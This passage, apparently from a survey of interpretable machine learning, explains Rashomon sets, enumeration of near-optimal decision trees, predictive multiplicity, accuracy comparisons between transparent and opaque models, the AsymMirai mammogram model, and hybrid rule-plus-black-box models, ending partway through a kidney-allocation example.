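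For their main argument, they therefore assume that every good complex model has a simple model within a distance δ, and that the losses of two models differ by at most K times the distance between them. The simple neighbour of the best complex model then has a loss of at most L(f*) + Kδ, which puts it in the Rashomon set if Kδ is no larger than θ. A large Rashomon set contains many good models that are far apart, each with its own simple neighbour, so there are also many simple models to choose from.

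The argument fails if the simple models are all clustered in one part of the complex class, or if a small change to a model can make its loss jump. It depends mostly on the assumption that complex models have simple ones close to them, which by itself guarantees one accurate simple model whatever the size of the set. Rudin and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable because shallow trees can approximate deeper ones, and because any boosted ensemble is equivalent to a single, deeper tree. But that tree may be much too deep to read, and the theory does not establish how shallow a tree can be before it loses accuracy on a particular dataset.

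Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that most of their conditions are hard to verify, and they suggest an indirect check. They ran five standard methods, from logistic regression to boosted trees, on the same 38 datasets. When the Rashomon ratio was large, all five performed within about 5 points of each other. When it was small, they sometimes performed alike and sometimes differed widely. An analyst can therefore run several standard methods first and treat similar results as a sign that it is worth searching for a transparent model. This is only a rough sign, since a gap of 5 points could do serious harm in a hospital.

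### The role of noisy outcomes

Whether a borrower defaults depends partly on events after the lender's decision, such as the loss of a job. Statisticians call this unpredictable part of the outcome noise. In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) explain how noise leads analysts to choose simpler models. Noise makes a model's measured error vary more from one sample to the next, so a complex model is more likely to fit accidents of the training data. When analysts see the complex model do worse on held-back cases, they switch to a simpler class of models, such as shallower trees. A larger share of the models in that class perform nearly as well as the best one, so an even simpler model is more likely to do well too.

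The researchers tested parts of this argument on real datasets. As they added noise, the trees that worked best on held-back cases became shallower. When they randomly changed up to 25% of the outcomes in 12 datasets, the number of near-optimal trees rose on average.

Noise also shrinks the measured accuracy gap between two models. If a share ρ of outcomes flips at random, a model with error rate e will have a measured error rate of e + ρ(1 − 2e). With ρ at 20%, error rates of 10% and 15% become 26% and 29%, so the gap falls from 5 points to 3. The smaller gap is the real one if the flips are chance events in the world, but if they are clerical mistakes in the records, the models still differ by 5 points in practice and the test understates the accuracy lost by choosing the less accurate one.

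Noise does not guarantee that a readable model will be accurate enough. In the same experiments, the best number of trees in a boosted ensemble also fell as noise increased, but a smaller ensemble can still be opaque. The researchers say that the link between noise and large Rashomon sets rests mostly on experiments rather than tight proofs. Parikh (2026), in *Why are there many equally good models?*, points out that the multiplicity caused by noise and small samples shrinks as the sample grows, so a lender with millions of records may have more use for a complex model than a hospital with a few thousand.

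The argument does not hold when a complicated rule determines the outcome without noise. For example, Rudin and colleagues explain that a simple model fitted to the outputs of an existing complex model will generally lose accuracy, because those outputs contain no noise. For decisions with noisy outcomes, such as bail and lending, they conclude that transparent models should often be the default. Much of this research comes from Rudin's own group at Duke University. The theory gives a reason to search for a transparent model but does not show how much accuracy such a model loses on real data.

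### Listing every near-optimal decision tree

A decision tree asks yes-or-no questions about a case until it reaches a leaf, which gives the prediction. With 20 yes-or-no features there are about 8.4 × 10^18 possible trees of depth four, so no program can test them one by one. *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (Xin, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) introduced TreeFARMS, the first program to list all the near-optimal trees.

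The user supplies a table of past cases with yes-or-no features and outcomes, a tolerance ε, and a penalty λ for each leaf, which favours small trees. The program scores each tree by

objective = share of cases misclassified + λ × number of leaves

It first finds the tree with the lowest objective and multiplies that value by 1 + ε to get a limit. Suppose λ is 0.01 and the best tree has four leaves and misclassifies 26% of cases, so its objective is 0.30. If ε is 0.05, the limit is 0.315. A tree with five leaves then qualifies if it misclassifies at most 26.5% of cases, and a tree with three leaves qualifies if it misclassifies at most 28.5%.

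The program then grows trees from the top and calculates the lowest objective that each unfinished tree could reach. It counts the errors in the finished leaves, adds the leaf penalty and assumes that the rest of the tree will make no errors. If an unfinished tree has three leaves and the finished ones already misclassify 29% of all cases, its objective cannot fall below 0.32. That exceeds the limit, so the program discards this tree and everything that could grow from it. It can discard more trees when some cases have identical features but different outcomes. If ten borrowers have identical features and three defaulted, every tree must misclassify at least three of the ten.

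Each question divides the cases into two groups. The program finds the possible subtrees for each group separately and joins those whose objectives add up to no more than the limit. Xin and colleagues illustrate this with ten cases and a limit of 0.40. A question splits the cases in half, with five possible subtrees on the left and three on the right:

| Left subtrees | Joined to the one right subtree with objective 0.20 | Joined to the two right subtrees with objective 0.10 |
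|---|---|---|
| One with objective 0.30 | 0.50, rejected | 0.40, two trees |
| Two with objective 0.20 | 0.40, two trees | 0.30, four trees |
| Two with objective 0.10 | 0.30, two trees | 0.20, four trees |

Of the 15 possible trees, 14 qualify. The program needs only six additions to count them because it stores subtrees with the same objective value together. The saving is large on real data, where millions of trees can share a few hundred objective values.

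The result is a compact store of trees that users can count, list or sample, and then filter by requirements that would have been hard to write into the objective. For example, a hospital could reject every tree in which asthma lowers the predicted risk of death, and a lender could reject every tree that uses an applicant's postcode.

TreeFARMS counts missed cases and false alarms equally, so the tree with the lowest objective may not have the highest net benefit. Xin and colleagues show that a wide enough tolerance also captures every tree that does well on balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to accuracy among positive and negative cases. In one example, the best tree by the original objective was a single leaf that made the same prediction for everyone, while the best by balanced accuracy had six leaves. *Falling Trees* (2026) adds that earlier methods for listing rule-based models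 do not account for predicted probabilities, which an organisation needs to apply a decision threshold. The organisation can calculate a probability for each leaf afterwards from the share of positive cases there, but should check it on new data.

The list can outgrow a computer's memory. For COMPAS, a dataset used to predict reoffending, a leaf penalty of 0.005 and a tolerance of 15% produced 10^12 trees. The search can also take too long. In *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026), TreeFARMS finished on only four of 24 datasets within limits of 90 hours and 200 gigabytes of memory. The number of features matters more than the number of cases. TreeFARMS took 12.5 seconds on 1.2 million taxi records with 27 features, but failed on 2,502 credit records with 65 features.

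The researchers' own program, PRAXIS, quickly estimates how good a tree each question could lead to and drops the questions whose estimates are too poor. It took 26 seconds on 30,000 credit records with 225 features, and 40 minutes on 11 million physics records. Where the researchers had a complete list for comparison, PRAXIS found more than 98% of the trees on average. That is enough for a hospital looking for one good tree that its doctors accept, but if PRAXIS finds no such tree, that doesn't prove none exists.

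Similar methods exist for additive models and for scoring systems, which add up small whole numbers of points. *CASHomon Sets* (2026) extends the search to several model classes at once, and notes that efficient methods still cover only a few.

### Images and language models

Nobody can list all the near-optimal neural networks for a task. *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed* (2026) describes a common substitute, training a model repeatedly on resampled data and studying the resulting collection. This shows how much good models vary, but it usually finds only part of the set. Retraining a neural network this way also produces only more neural networks, so it doesn't provide a readable alternative.

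The case for simple models is weaker for images and text, where Rudin and colleagues accept that specialised neural networks are the clear choice. They also allow exceptions to their preference for transparent models when no reason is needed for the output, as in tracing the outline of an organ on a scan, or when there is no practical way to build a transparent model.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) instead builds the requirement into training. It restricts the Rashomon set while the model is learning, so developers do not have to search through finished models. One motive is that even a perfectly faithful explanation added after training describes only one of many equally accurate models, and another training run could produce one that works quite differently inside. A language model trained this way may be easier to inspect, but it is still far too large for anyone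 to read in full, as they could a short decision tree.

### Setting the tolerance

Researchers often choose the tolerance for convenience. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) tried a range of values and settled on 15% above the lowest error, in the middle of a range where the size of the set of qualifying models was stable. Even at this tolerance, only boosted ensembles qualified on a dataset of Californian house prices. An organisation needs to base its tolerance on how large a difference in error its test data can detect and how large a difference it can accept.

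Suppose a hospital tests an opaque and a transparent model on 2,000 cases and they disagree on 160. The opaque model is right on 90 of these and the transparent one on 70. On the other 1,840 cases both are right or both are wrong, so only the disagreements affect the gap, which is 20 / 2,000, or 1 percentage point. Its standard error, a measure of how far chance typically moves such an estimate, is

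√(160 − 20² / 2,000) / 2,000 = 0.0063

or about 0.63 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.2 to 2.2 points, so the hospital cannot tell the gap from zero. If the models were equally accurate, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 90 to 70 would occur about 13% of the time.

Comparing the models case by case is important because it gives a smaller standard error. If the hospital had only the two scores, 85% and 84%, and treated them as coming from separate groups of 2,000 patients, it would calculate a standard error of 1.14 points, nearly twice as large.

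Failing to detect a gap does not show that the models are equally accurate. The same results are compatible with a loss of 2.2 points, which would mean 2,200 more errors in every 100,000 decisions. If the hospital can accept a loss of at most 2 points, it has not yet shown that the transparent model is accurate enough. With 8,000 cases and the same proportions, the interval would run from 0.4 to 1.6 points. The opaque model would then be clearly more accurate, but the transparent one would be within the hospital's limit. The hospital should therefore compare the interval with the largest acceptable loss, for both accuracy and net benefit.

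An analyst who tries thousands of decision trees on the same 2,000 test cases and keeps the best one will overestimate its accuracy, because some trees do well by luck. The analyst should choose the tree using other data and save the test cases for the final comparison.

### When equally accurate models disagree about a person

In the hospital example, the choice of model changes the prediction for 160 people, or 8% of those tested. *Model Multiplicity* (Black, Raghavan and Barocas, 2022) uses the term predictive multiplicity for disagreement between equally accurate models about the same cases. Parikh cites research in which the classification of more than 10% of people depended on which near-optimal model the analyst chose.

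Decisions are harder to justify when equally accurate models disagree about them. A lender cannot tell a rejected applicant that accuracy required the refusal if an equally accurate model would have approved the loan. Black and colleagues argue that developers should therefore state what they want from a model besides accuracy and document why they chose the one they use. They distinguish an arbitrary choice, which nobody has thought about, from a deliberate decision to choose at random, which can be defensible.

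Some legal scholars are less troubled. Kim argues that nobody is entitled to one model over another equally accurate one. Creel and Hellman think arbitrariness is a problem only when every lender uses the same model, because a person rejected by one then has no chance with the others. If lenders choose different models, multiplicity may even help that person. But a patient in an emergency department can rarely go elsewhere for a second prediction, so this argument is weaker for hospitals.

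Two good reasons for choosing one of several equally accurate models are that it can be checked and that it relies on facts a rejected applicant can change. But a developer can also use this freedom of choice to hide discrimination. Black and colleagues describe two credit models that made identical predictions, although one based its decisions on gender and the other on income and tax payments. A developer with a million trees to choose from could look for one whose rule looks reasonable but still disadvantages a particular group. Reviewers therefore need to compare outcomes between groups as well as read the rule.

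### Equal accuracy does not carry over to new populations

Models that do equally well on test data can behave differently elsewhere. Parikh gives the example of two inputs with a correlation of 0.99. A model that relies on one will be about as accurate as a model that relies on the other, as long as the inputs stay correlated. If that correlation weakens in another hospital or after a change in the economy, one model may fail while the other still works.

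D'Amour and colleagues found such differences in neural networks, including some that analyze images of eyes and skin. Networks with similar accuracy on held-back data behaved differently when conditions changed, even if they differed only in the random seed, the number that sets the random steps in training. Small trees may be more stable. When Xin and colleagues removed 1% of the cases from a dataset, trees that had done well usually still did well, but this is a very mild test compared with moving from hospital inpatients to people treated at home.

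In the pneumonia project, a tree that treated asthma as protective and one that ignored it might have been equally accurate on the inpatient records, but they would have sent different patients home. Parikh notes that a larger sample does not remove multiplicity caused by missing information, and that resolving it takes different data or further assumptions. To measure how well either tree works for patients at home, the hospital would need outcomes from patients treated at home.

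## How much accuracy transparent models lose on real data

Rudin's claim that the trade-off between accuracy and readability is a myth applies mainly to structured data with meaningful features, such as a table with columns for age and missed payments. She argues that once an analyst has prepared such data well, neural networks, boosted trees and random forests often do no better than logistic regression or a short list of rules.

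One of Cynthia Rudin's examples is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict reoffending. It uses more than 130 facts about a defendant, yet three rules based on age and number of past crimes are equally accurate. In her own work on predicting failures in New York City's electricity grid, the algorithms she tried on a fixed set of data differed in accuracy by at most 1%. Reading the models then revealed faults in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly. The most accurate models that resulted were short and readable, so she concludes that readability can increase accuracy. But an opaque model could use the corrected data too, so the example supports using readable models during development more than it supports choosing one at the end.

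*The Price of Interpretability* (2019) starts from the opposite position, observing that many practitioners don't want to give up the accuracy of opaque models, and that interpretability is hard to define and even harder to quantify. The two positions are closer than Rudin's word "myth" implies, because she allows that some high-stakes problem might require an opaque model and says only that she has not yet found one. She also objects to unfair comparisons, such as a 1984 decision tree method against a 2018 neural network. A fair test compares the best transparent model with the best opaque one, and both have improved since she wrote.

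### How an additive model works

The transparent model that does best in most recent comparisons is the explainable boosting machine (EBM), an additive model of the kind that Caruana and colleagues fitted to the pneumonia records. It calculates a score for each case:

score = β + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + a few terms for pairs of inputs

Here β is a starting value, x₁ and x₂ are inputs, and each f is the curve for one input. For a yes-or-no outcome, the score is the logarithm of the odds, and a fixed formula turns it into a probability. Suppose the starting value is −2.0 and a patient's age adds 0.8, a fever adds 0.3 and asthma subtracts 0.4. The total is −1.3, a 21% risk of death. If a doctor sets the asthma term to zero, the total becomes −0.9 and the risk rises to 29%.

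Logistic regression has the same form but uses a straight line for each input, while an EBM learns the shape of each curve from the data. It starts with flat curves and goes through the inputs in turn. For each one, it fits a small decision tree to the remaining errors, using only that input, and adds a fraction of the result to the input's curve. Over many rounds, these additions build a detailed curve that may rise, level off or jump. The training algorithm then searches for the pairs of inputs that would most reduce the remaining errors and adds a two-way chart for each pair. Krishnamoorthy (2026), in *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data*, points out that this search can miss two inputs that predict almost nothing separately but a great deal together.

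### Comparisons with boosted trees and neural networks

Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off*, compared seven additive models with seven common machine learning models on 20 tabular datasets. After 68,500 runs, including an extensive search for good settings, they concluded that there is no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability on such data. This rules out the idea that only opaque models can be highly accurate, but a bank can't use it to predict how large an accuracy gap to expect. One of the researchers, Mathias Kraus, helped develop one of the additive models that did well.

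*Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (2025), a review of 143 papers that tried both kinds of model on 430 datasets in all, also finds that neither consistently performed better. Neural networks tended to do better on datasets that were larger or had more inputs, although their advantage narrowed over time. A hospital with a few thousand records is therefore less likely to lose accuracy with an additive model than a lender with millions. However, boosted trees were the dominant method for tabular data for most of this period, so they would have been a harder test for additive models than neural networks were.

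*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026), the largest comparison of transparent models, compares 16 methods on 216 real datasets. Nine methods predicted quantities on 137 of the datasets, and seven predicted yes-or-no outcomes on the other 79. For quantities, the ranking was clear, with EBMs and symbolic regression (which searches for a formula that fits the data) first and linear models last. For yes-or-no outcomes, EBMs had a slight advantage, but the methods' scores overlapped heavily and no characteristic of a dataset reliably predicted which method would score best.

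Billa and colleagues included no opaque models, so their results do not measure the accuracy gap. But they show that a gap measured against a linear model can come more from the limits of linear models than from transparency, particularly when predicting a quantity such as a cost or a length of stay. For yes-or-no outcomes, an analyst has to try several transparent methods, because no property of the data shows in advance which will work best.

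Krishnamoorthy measured the gap in accuracy by comparing two programs for boosted trees, LightGBM and XGBoost, with an EBM and more compact models on 24 real datasets from fields such as credit, marketing and health. He chose each model's settings using data separate from the test data. RuleFit, one of the compact models, takes rules from a collection of trees and gives each rule a weight.

| Model | Average AUC | Cases classified correctly | Parts to inspect |
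|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 0.9094 | 87.85% | 3,051 |
| EBM | 0.9080 | 87.41% | 2,278 |
| XGBoost | 0.9079 | 87.39% | 1,674 |
| RuleFit | 0.9003 | 86.60% | 133 |
| Krishnamoorthy's own model (better version) | 0.9002 | 86.81% | 140 |

The EBM's AUC is only 0.0014 below LightGBM's. XGBoost, which is as opaque as LightGBM, does no better than the EBM, so on these datasets choosing XGBoost over LightGBM lowers AUC as much as choosing the transparent model does. On another 16 artificial datasets, which Krishnamoorthy designed to contain strong interactions between inputs, the EBM had the highest average.

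In the third column, the EBM's accuracy is 0.44 percentage points lower than LightGBM's, which means 44 more errors in every 10,000 decisions. The lender in the earlier example lost 3.5 million a year from only 25 extra errors per 10,000 applicants. The 0.44-point gap is an average over 24 datasets, and the gap on a particular organisation's data could be larger or smaller.

### Whether a model with thousands of parts is readable

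The last column of the table shows how many pieces a reviewer would have to go through to describe each model completely. By this count an EBM is hardly simpler than boosted trees, but Krishnamoorthy warns that the pieces are not equivalent. For boosted trees he counted leaves, and for the EBM he counted the values stored in its curves and charts. An EBM with 20 inputs and 100 values for each has 2,000 pieces, but a reader sees them as 20 curves. The leaves of a boosted ensemble can't be grouped like this, because each input affects the prediction through many leaves and in combination with other inputs.

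Billa and colleagues distinguish models that a person can work through from start to finish from models whose parts each have a clear meaning. They put short decision trees in the first group and EBMs in the second. Rudin sets a demanding standard for the first kind of readability. She prefers models small enough to show how all the inputs work together, citing research suggesting that people can keep about seven things in mind at once. Twenty curves don't meet that standard, and neither do RuleFit's 133 rules and weights, since a typical rule has three or four conditions.

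How much this matters depends on the reviewer's task. A doctor looking for something like the asthma rule can check an EBM one curve at a time and needs only one curve to find it. A loan officer who has to retrace a whole decision by hand needs a much smaller model. Moving from LightGBM to the EBM lowers the average AUC by 0.0014, while moving to RuleFit lowers it by 0.0091, so most of the loss in these results comes from making the model compact. Billa and colleagues also found that methods designed to produce compact models needed significantly more training time.

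### Foundation models for tables

The most accurate alternatives to transparent models are now tabular foundation models, not boosted trees. A tabular foundation model is a large neural network that its developers train once, usually on millions of artificial tables. A hospital can give it a table of past patients and their outcomes, and the network predicts a new patient's outcome without any further training. Because the prediction depends on both the network's weights and the entire table, there is even less of a fixed rule to read than with boosted trees.

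The main public test of such models is TabArena, a benchmark that still accepts new entries. LightGBM was near the top when *TabArena* (2025) introduced it. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the full ranking from autumn 2026, with 99 entries on 51 datasets. Foundation models hold the first ten places. LightGBM's best entry is 25th and the best EBM is 58th, although many entries are the same method with different settings.

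TabArena ranks models by Elo rating, a system from chess. *Xiaomi-TabLDM* (2026) explains that the ratings come from comparing models in pairs on each dataset, with a basic random forest fixed at 1,000 points. A model rated 400 points above another should beat it on about ten datasets for each one it loses.

| Model | All 51 datasets | 38 with categories to predict | 13 with quantities to predict |
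|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (foundation model) | 1,957 | 1,920 | 2,395 |
| LimiX-2 (foundation model) | 1,948 | 1,929 | 2,269 |
| LightGBM, several versions combined | 1,411 | 1,416 | 1,515 |
| EBM, several versions combined | 1,254 | 1,302 | 1,150 |
| EBM, one version | 1,220 | 1,268 | 1,105 |
| Linear model, several versions combined | 988 | 1,070 | 435 |

Based on the overall ratings, LightGBM should beat the combined EBM on about 71% of datasets, and Kumo-Tabular should beat it on about 98%. The rating for one EBM, which is slightly lower, is more relevant to an organisation that wants a single set of curves. The EBM is much further behind in the ratings for predicting quantities, although these are less certain because they rest on only 13 datasets. In the tests by Billa and colleagues, it was among the best transparent methods for that task.

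Elo counts a narrow win the same as a wide one, so it doesn't show how much accuracy differs between models. TabArena therefore also reports how far the best model's error on each dataset is below each other model's. When the task is to predict a category, the best model's error is on average 22.1% below the EBM's, 19.3% below LightGBM's and 4.1% below LimiX-2's. With two categories, the error is 1 minus the AUC, so if an EBM has an AUC of 0.900, these averages correspond to roughly 0.903 for LightGBM and 0.919 for LimiX-2. This is only an illustration, because the averages also include datasets with more than two categories, which TabArena scores differently.

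Rudin's claim holds up fairly well against boosted trees, at least for yes-or-no outcomes. It holds up less well against the new foundation models, whose lead of nearly 0.02 is more than ten times the gap that Krishnamoorthy found between LightGBM and the EBM. One of her objections still applies, since TabArena uses fixed datasets, so nobody can improve the data after reading a model. But a hospital that rejects foundation models because of comparisons with boosted trees is relying on evidence about less accurate models.

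The lead may be smaller under realistic conditions. Cheng and colleagues also report results from BeyondArena, a set of 142 datasets that includes tests on later periods and on groups of cases missing from the training data. Kumo-Tabular leads LightGBM by about 260 points at predicting categories on BeyondArena, compared with about 500 on TabArena. The datasets also differ in other ways, including size, so the test conditions may not be the cause of the smaller lead. The BeyondArena ranking includes linear models but no EBM, so it doesn't show how well the best transparent models would do.

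*Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (Jia, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses a foundation model, TabPFN, to improve a transparent model, the EBM. The method runs TabPFN on a dataset, finds which combinations of inputs most often affect its predictions, and adds those combinations to the EBM. This generally gave better predictions than the EBM's usual way of choosing pairs. Among six models predicting quantities on small datasets, the improved EBM had an average rank of 2.26, ahead of XGBoost at 3.30 but behind TabPFN at 1.63. The method can also add combinations of three inputs, which are harder to show on a chart.

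Another approach makes only the last step of a foundation model visible, so the model is easier to check but still not transparent. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (Miftachov, Charron and Valentin, 2026) describes a foundation model rebuilt so that each prediction is a weighted average of the outcomes of past cases. On 55 datasets, it performed about as well as existing foundation models. A doctor could see that a patient's predicted risk came mostly from, say, 12 earlier patients, and look up their records. Why those patients count as similar would remain hidden, because an opaque network still calculates the similarity.

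### Mammograms

The columns of a table already mean something to a reader, but a single pixel does not, and the meaning of a word depends on the words around it. A model for images or text therefore has to build its own features before it can make predictions, and neural networks have an advantage in doing this. Rudin argues that developers can still make parts of such a network interpretable without losing accuracy. Her group's work on mammograms is a useful test of that argument.

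Mirai is a neural network that uses a mammogram to estimate a woman's risk of developing breast cancer over the next one to five years. Donnelly, Moffett and colleagues (*AsymMirai*, 2024) suspected that it relies heavily on differences between the left and right breasts, and built a simpler model, AsymMirai, that uses only those differences. AsymMirai keeps the first part of Mirai, which turns the images into features, and replaces the rest with an interpretable module (Radiological Society of North America, *Researchers Develop Deep Learning Model to Predict Breast Cancer*).

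*VMRA-MaR* (2025), which builds on this work, describes the calculation. The first part of the network produces a grid for each breast, with a list of numbers for each small area of tissue. The program flips one grid so that matching areas line up, then subtracts one list from the other for each pair. It measures the size of each difference by squaring the numbers, adding them and taking the square root. If the lists for two matching areas are (3, 1) and (0, 5), the difference is (3, −4) and its size is 5. The program finds the largest difference and its location. A radiologist can look at that location and judge whether the tissue really differs.

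This simplification reduced accuracy:

| Period | Mirai: AUC (95% interval) | AsymMirai: AUC (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 0.84 (0.79 to 0.89) | 0.79 (0.73 to 0.85) |
| Five years | 0.71 (0.68 to 0.74) | 0.66 (0.63 to 0.69) |

The intervals overlap, but direct comparisons between the two models make chance an unlikely explanation for either gap (p = 0.002 at one year and below 0.001 at five). An AUC of 0.5 is chance, so AsymMirai loses almost a quarter of Mirai's advantage over guessing at five years. *AI image analysis as the basis for risk-stratified screening* describes a study in which Mirai had a five-year AUC of 0.67, compared with 0.61 for Tyrer-Cuzick, a traditional clinical risk model. The patients were different, so the figures are not directly comparable, but AsymMirai's loss of 0.05 is nearly as large as Mirai's lead over Tyrer-Cuzick in that study.

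According to Diagnostic Imaging, Mirai's lead over AsymMirai was larger among women aged 50 to 70, at 6% to 8%, and among African American women, at 6% to 9%. A hospital that chose AsymMirai for its readability would therefore lose more accuracy for these women than for other patients.

Donnelly and colleagues conclude that left-right differences predict risk nearly as well as Mirai does and are a key to its reasoning. The evidence for the second conclusion is mixed. AuntMinnie's *AI model predicts 5-year breast cancer risk from mammogram data* reports a correlation of about 0.7 between Mirai's predictions and those of the simpler model, AsymMirai. That is strong, but it means AsymMirai's predictions account for only about half of the variation in Mirai's. Donnelly and colleagues also report a three-year AUC of 0.92 for AsymMirai in 183 patients for whom it repeatedly highlighted the same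 tissue. This may help to identify patients whose scores can be trusted more, but the group is small and the result is weak evidence of the model's accuracy for the average woman at a screening clinic.

AsymMirai is also only partly readable. A radiologist can see where the largest difference is, but not what the numbers in the grid stand for, because they still come from Mirai's neural network. In *Mammo-FM*, Ghosh, Joshi and colleagues (2025) try to address this by replacing the first part of both models with one trained on mammograms together with radiologists' written reports. It can highlight the sentences in a patient's report that match the areas behind a prediction. This gives the radiologist a written description to check, although the match comes from another opaque network.

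The published gap between Mirai and AsymMirai may not apply at another hospital, because Mirai's own accuracy varies. *Validation of the Mirai model for predicting breast cancer risk* reports a five-year AUC of 0.63 for Mirai in 3,110 Mexican women. The AUC was also 0.63 for images from one manufacturer's machines but 0.55 for another's, though the second figure is very uncertain. The drop from 0.71 to 0.63 is larger than the gap between the two models, so a clinic needs to test both on its own patients and machines to find out how much accuracy it would lose by using the readable one.

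## Using transparent rules for most cases and a complex model for the rest

An organisation can use different models for different cases. Many cases are easy, and a few short rules may decide them as well as boosted trees would. A hybrid model applies transparent rules to the cases they can decide and an opaque model to the rest. The organisation then loses accuracy only on the cases that the rules decide, and it can choose those cases to keep the loss small.

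### How a hybrid model divides the cases

Wang and Lin (2019), in *Hybrid Predictive Model*, start with an existing opaque model and look for two sets of rules that can replace it on part of the data. The combined system predicts yes if a new case matches a rule in the first set, and no if it matches only rules in the second. If the case matches neither set, the opaque model makes the prediction. Their training program balances the errors of the whole system, the number of conditions in the rules, and the model's coverage, which is the share of cases decided by the rules.

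*When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed* reproduces a hybrid model that uses three rules to predict reoffending. Two rules predict that defendants aged 30 or over will not reoffend, one for those with no earlier crimes and the other for those with one to three. The third predicts that defendants aged 24 to 30 with more than five earlier crimes will reoffend. A random forest makes the prediction for everyone else. Each rule fully explains the predictions for the defendants it covers, because everyone who matches it gets the same prediction. The rules also show why a case went to the random forest, because only cases that match none of them do.

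Wang and Lin's method needs only the opaque model's predictions on past cases. A hospital could therefore add rules to a commercial model whose workings are secret.

*Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models* (Ferry, Laberge and Aïvodji, 2023) compares two orders of training. Training the opaque model first lets the rules correct some of its mistakes, while training the rules first lets the developer focus the opaque model on the cases the rules don't cover. In the paper's experiments, this focus raised the opaque model's accuracy on those cases by up to 2.27 percentage points, although too much of it sometimes made the model overfit the training data. The paper's program also lets the user set a minimum share of cases for the rules to handle, which earlier methods could not guarantee.

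Decision trees offer a simpler way to build a hybrid. Schwartz, Berton and van Erven (2026), in *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees*, take an ordinary tree and let some of its leaves pass their cases to an opaque model. A leaf does so when

opaque model's errors + λ × number of cases < errors of the leaf's own best answer

Here λ is the number of errors that one unreadable decision counts as. If λ is 0.1, the organisation would accept one more error to get ten more readable decisions. Suppose a leaf holds 100 cases, its best answer is wrong for 30 of them, and the opaque model is wrong for 18. Using the opaque model gives a total of 28, made up of 18 errors plus 10 for the 100 unreadable decisions. That is less than 30, so the cases go to the opaque model. If λ were 0.15, the total would be 33 and the cases would stay at the leaf.

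Schwartz and colleagues expected this method to be only a baseline for two more elaborate ones, including an exact search for the best tree. On 15 real datasets, all the methods had average scores within 0.6 points of each other. A bank can therefore build a reasonable hybrid with standard software.

### How much accuracy hybrid models keep

Wang and Lin used census records to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. AdaBoost, a boosted ensemble, was right in 85.6% of cases. A hybrid, in which two rules with nine conditions in total decided 71.6% of cases and AdaBoost decided the rest, was right in 85.0%. An ordinary decision tree also scored 85.0%, and a reader could check how it decided every case. The tree could have almost 30 leaves, so the hybrid's advantage here was its short rules. An organisation should compare a hybrid with the best fully transparent model as well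 as with the opaque one.

The results on their other datasets varied. When survey data on young people's exposure to violence was used to predict who would commit an offence, two rules covered 80% of cases and the hybrid was about as accurate as XGBoost alone. When the task was to predict who would accept a shopping coupon or whom New York police would frisk, accuracy fell steadily as the rules covered more cases.

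*Multistage Defer Trees for Hybrid Interpretability* (Heile, Seltzer and colleagues, 2026) uses several small trees in a row. Each tree passes its difficult cases to the next, and the last tree passes what remains to XGBoost. The table gives the share of test cases each model classified correctly when XGBoost decided at most a quarter of the hybrid's cases.

| Dataset | Single tree | Hybrid | XGBoost alone |
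|---|---|---|---|
| California housing | 88.9% | 91.0% | 91.0% |
| Spam emails | 92.5% | 95.0% | 95.3% |
| Home equity credit | 70.5% | 70.6% | 71.2% |
| Telescope signals | 85.4% | 87.6% | 88.5% |
| Rl, a dataset with an unusually wide gap | 76.1% | 79.7% | 82.8% |

On the housing and spam data, the hybrid recovers nearly all the accuracy that the single tree loses. On Rl it recovers only about half. To come within 2 points of XGBoost on all 25 datasets in the study, the hybrid had to send about 40% of cases to the complex model. The share of cases an organisation can leave to the rules without losing too much accuracy therefore depends on its data.

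Heile and colleagues also warn that a hybrid may pass cases to the opaque model for the wrong reason. If that model has memorised part of its training data, it looks especially accurate on that part. The training program then tends to send it similar cases, and it does badly on them. In their tests, the opaque model's error rate on new cases of this kind could be more than ten times the simple part's error rate on its own cases. Some of that difference may exist because the simple part keeps the easy cases. An organisation needs to test the two parts separately, since the overall score can be good even when the opaque part is weak.

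Hybrids can also work with images. Schwartz and colleagues used a neural network to detect 112 bird features that people can name, and a decision tree to identify the species from those features. The tree could pass difficult photographs to a second network. It classified 57% of the photographs itself, and the whole system was as accurate as a common design that uses a neural network for both steps. A reader can follow how the tree got from the features to the species, but how the first network detected the features is still opaque, as it is in AsymMirai.

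### Deciding when a kidney should leave the waiting-list order

In 2023, nearly 30% of the kidneys that American surgeons recovered from dead donors were never transplanted. For each kidney, a computer ranks the compatible people on the waiting list, and the donation organisation offers it to them in order while the kidney deteriorates. If the organisation thinks the offers will take too long, it can leave the standard order and look for someone who will accept the kidney quickly, but this passes over people with a stronger claim.

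Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026), in *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, built a hybrid model that predicts whether a transplant team will accept a kidney for one of the first 100 people on the list. They used records of 143,821 kidneys from 2016 to 2019 and 2023 to mid-2025, and kept 21,574 of them for the final test. About 65% of the test kidneys were accepted for someone in the first 100.

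Keeping the standard order for a kidney that finds no early taker has a cost of 1. Leaving the order for a kidney that would have found one has a cost of β. If p is the probability of early acceptance, the expected costs are

keeping the order: 1 − p

leaving the order: β × p

These are equal when p = 1/(1 + β), by the same reasoning as for a medical treatment threshold. Pollack and colleagues set β at 0.5, which treats risking the loss of a kidney as twice as bad as needlessly passing over people on the list. A kidney should then be offered out of order if its chance of early acceptance is below two thirds.

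The transparent part consists of two sets of rules. One is a decision tree, and the other is a selection of 80 rules from a random forest. The researchers measured how often kidneys matching each rule found an early taker, using records that had played no part in creating the rules. They then calculated a 99% confidence interval for that rate. If n kidneys match a rule and a share r of them found an early taker, the interval is

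[ r + z²/2n ± z √( r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 2.58

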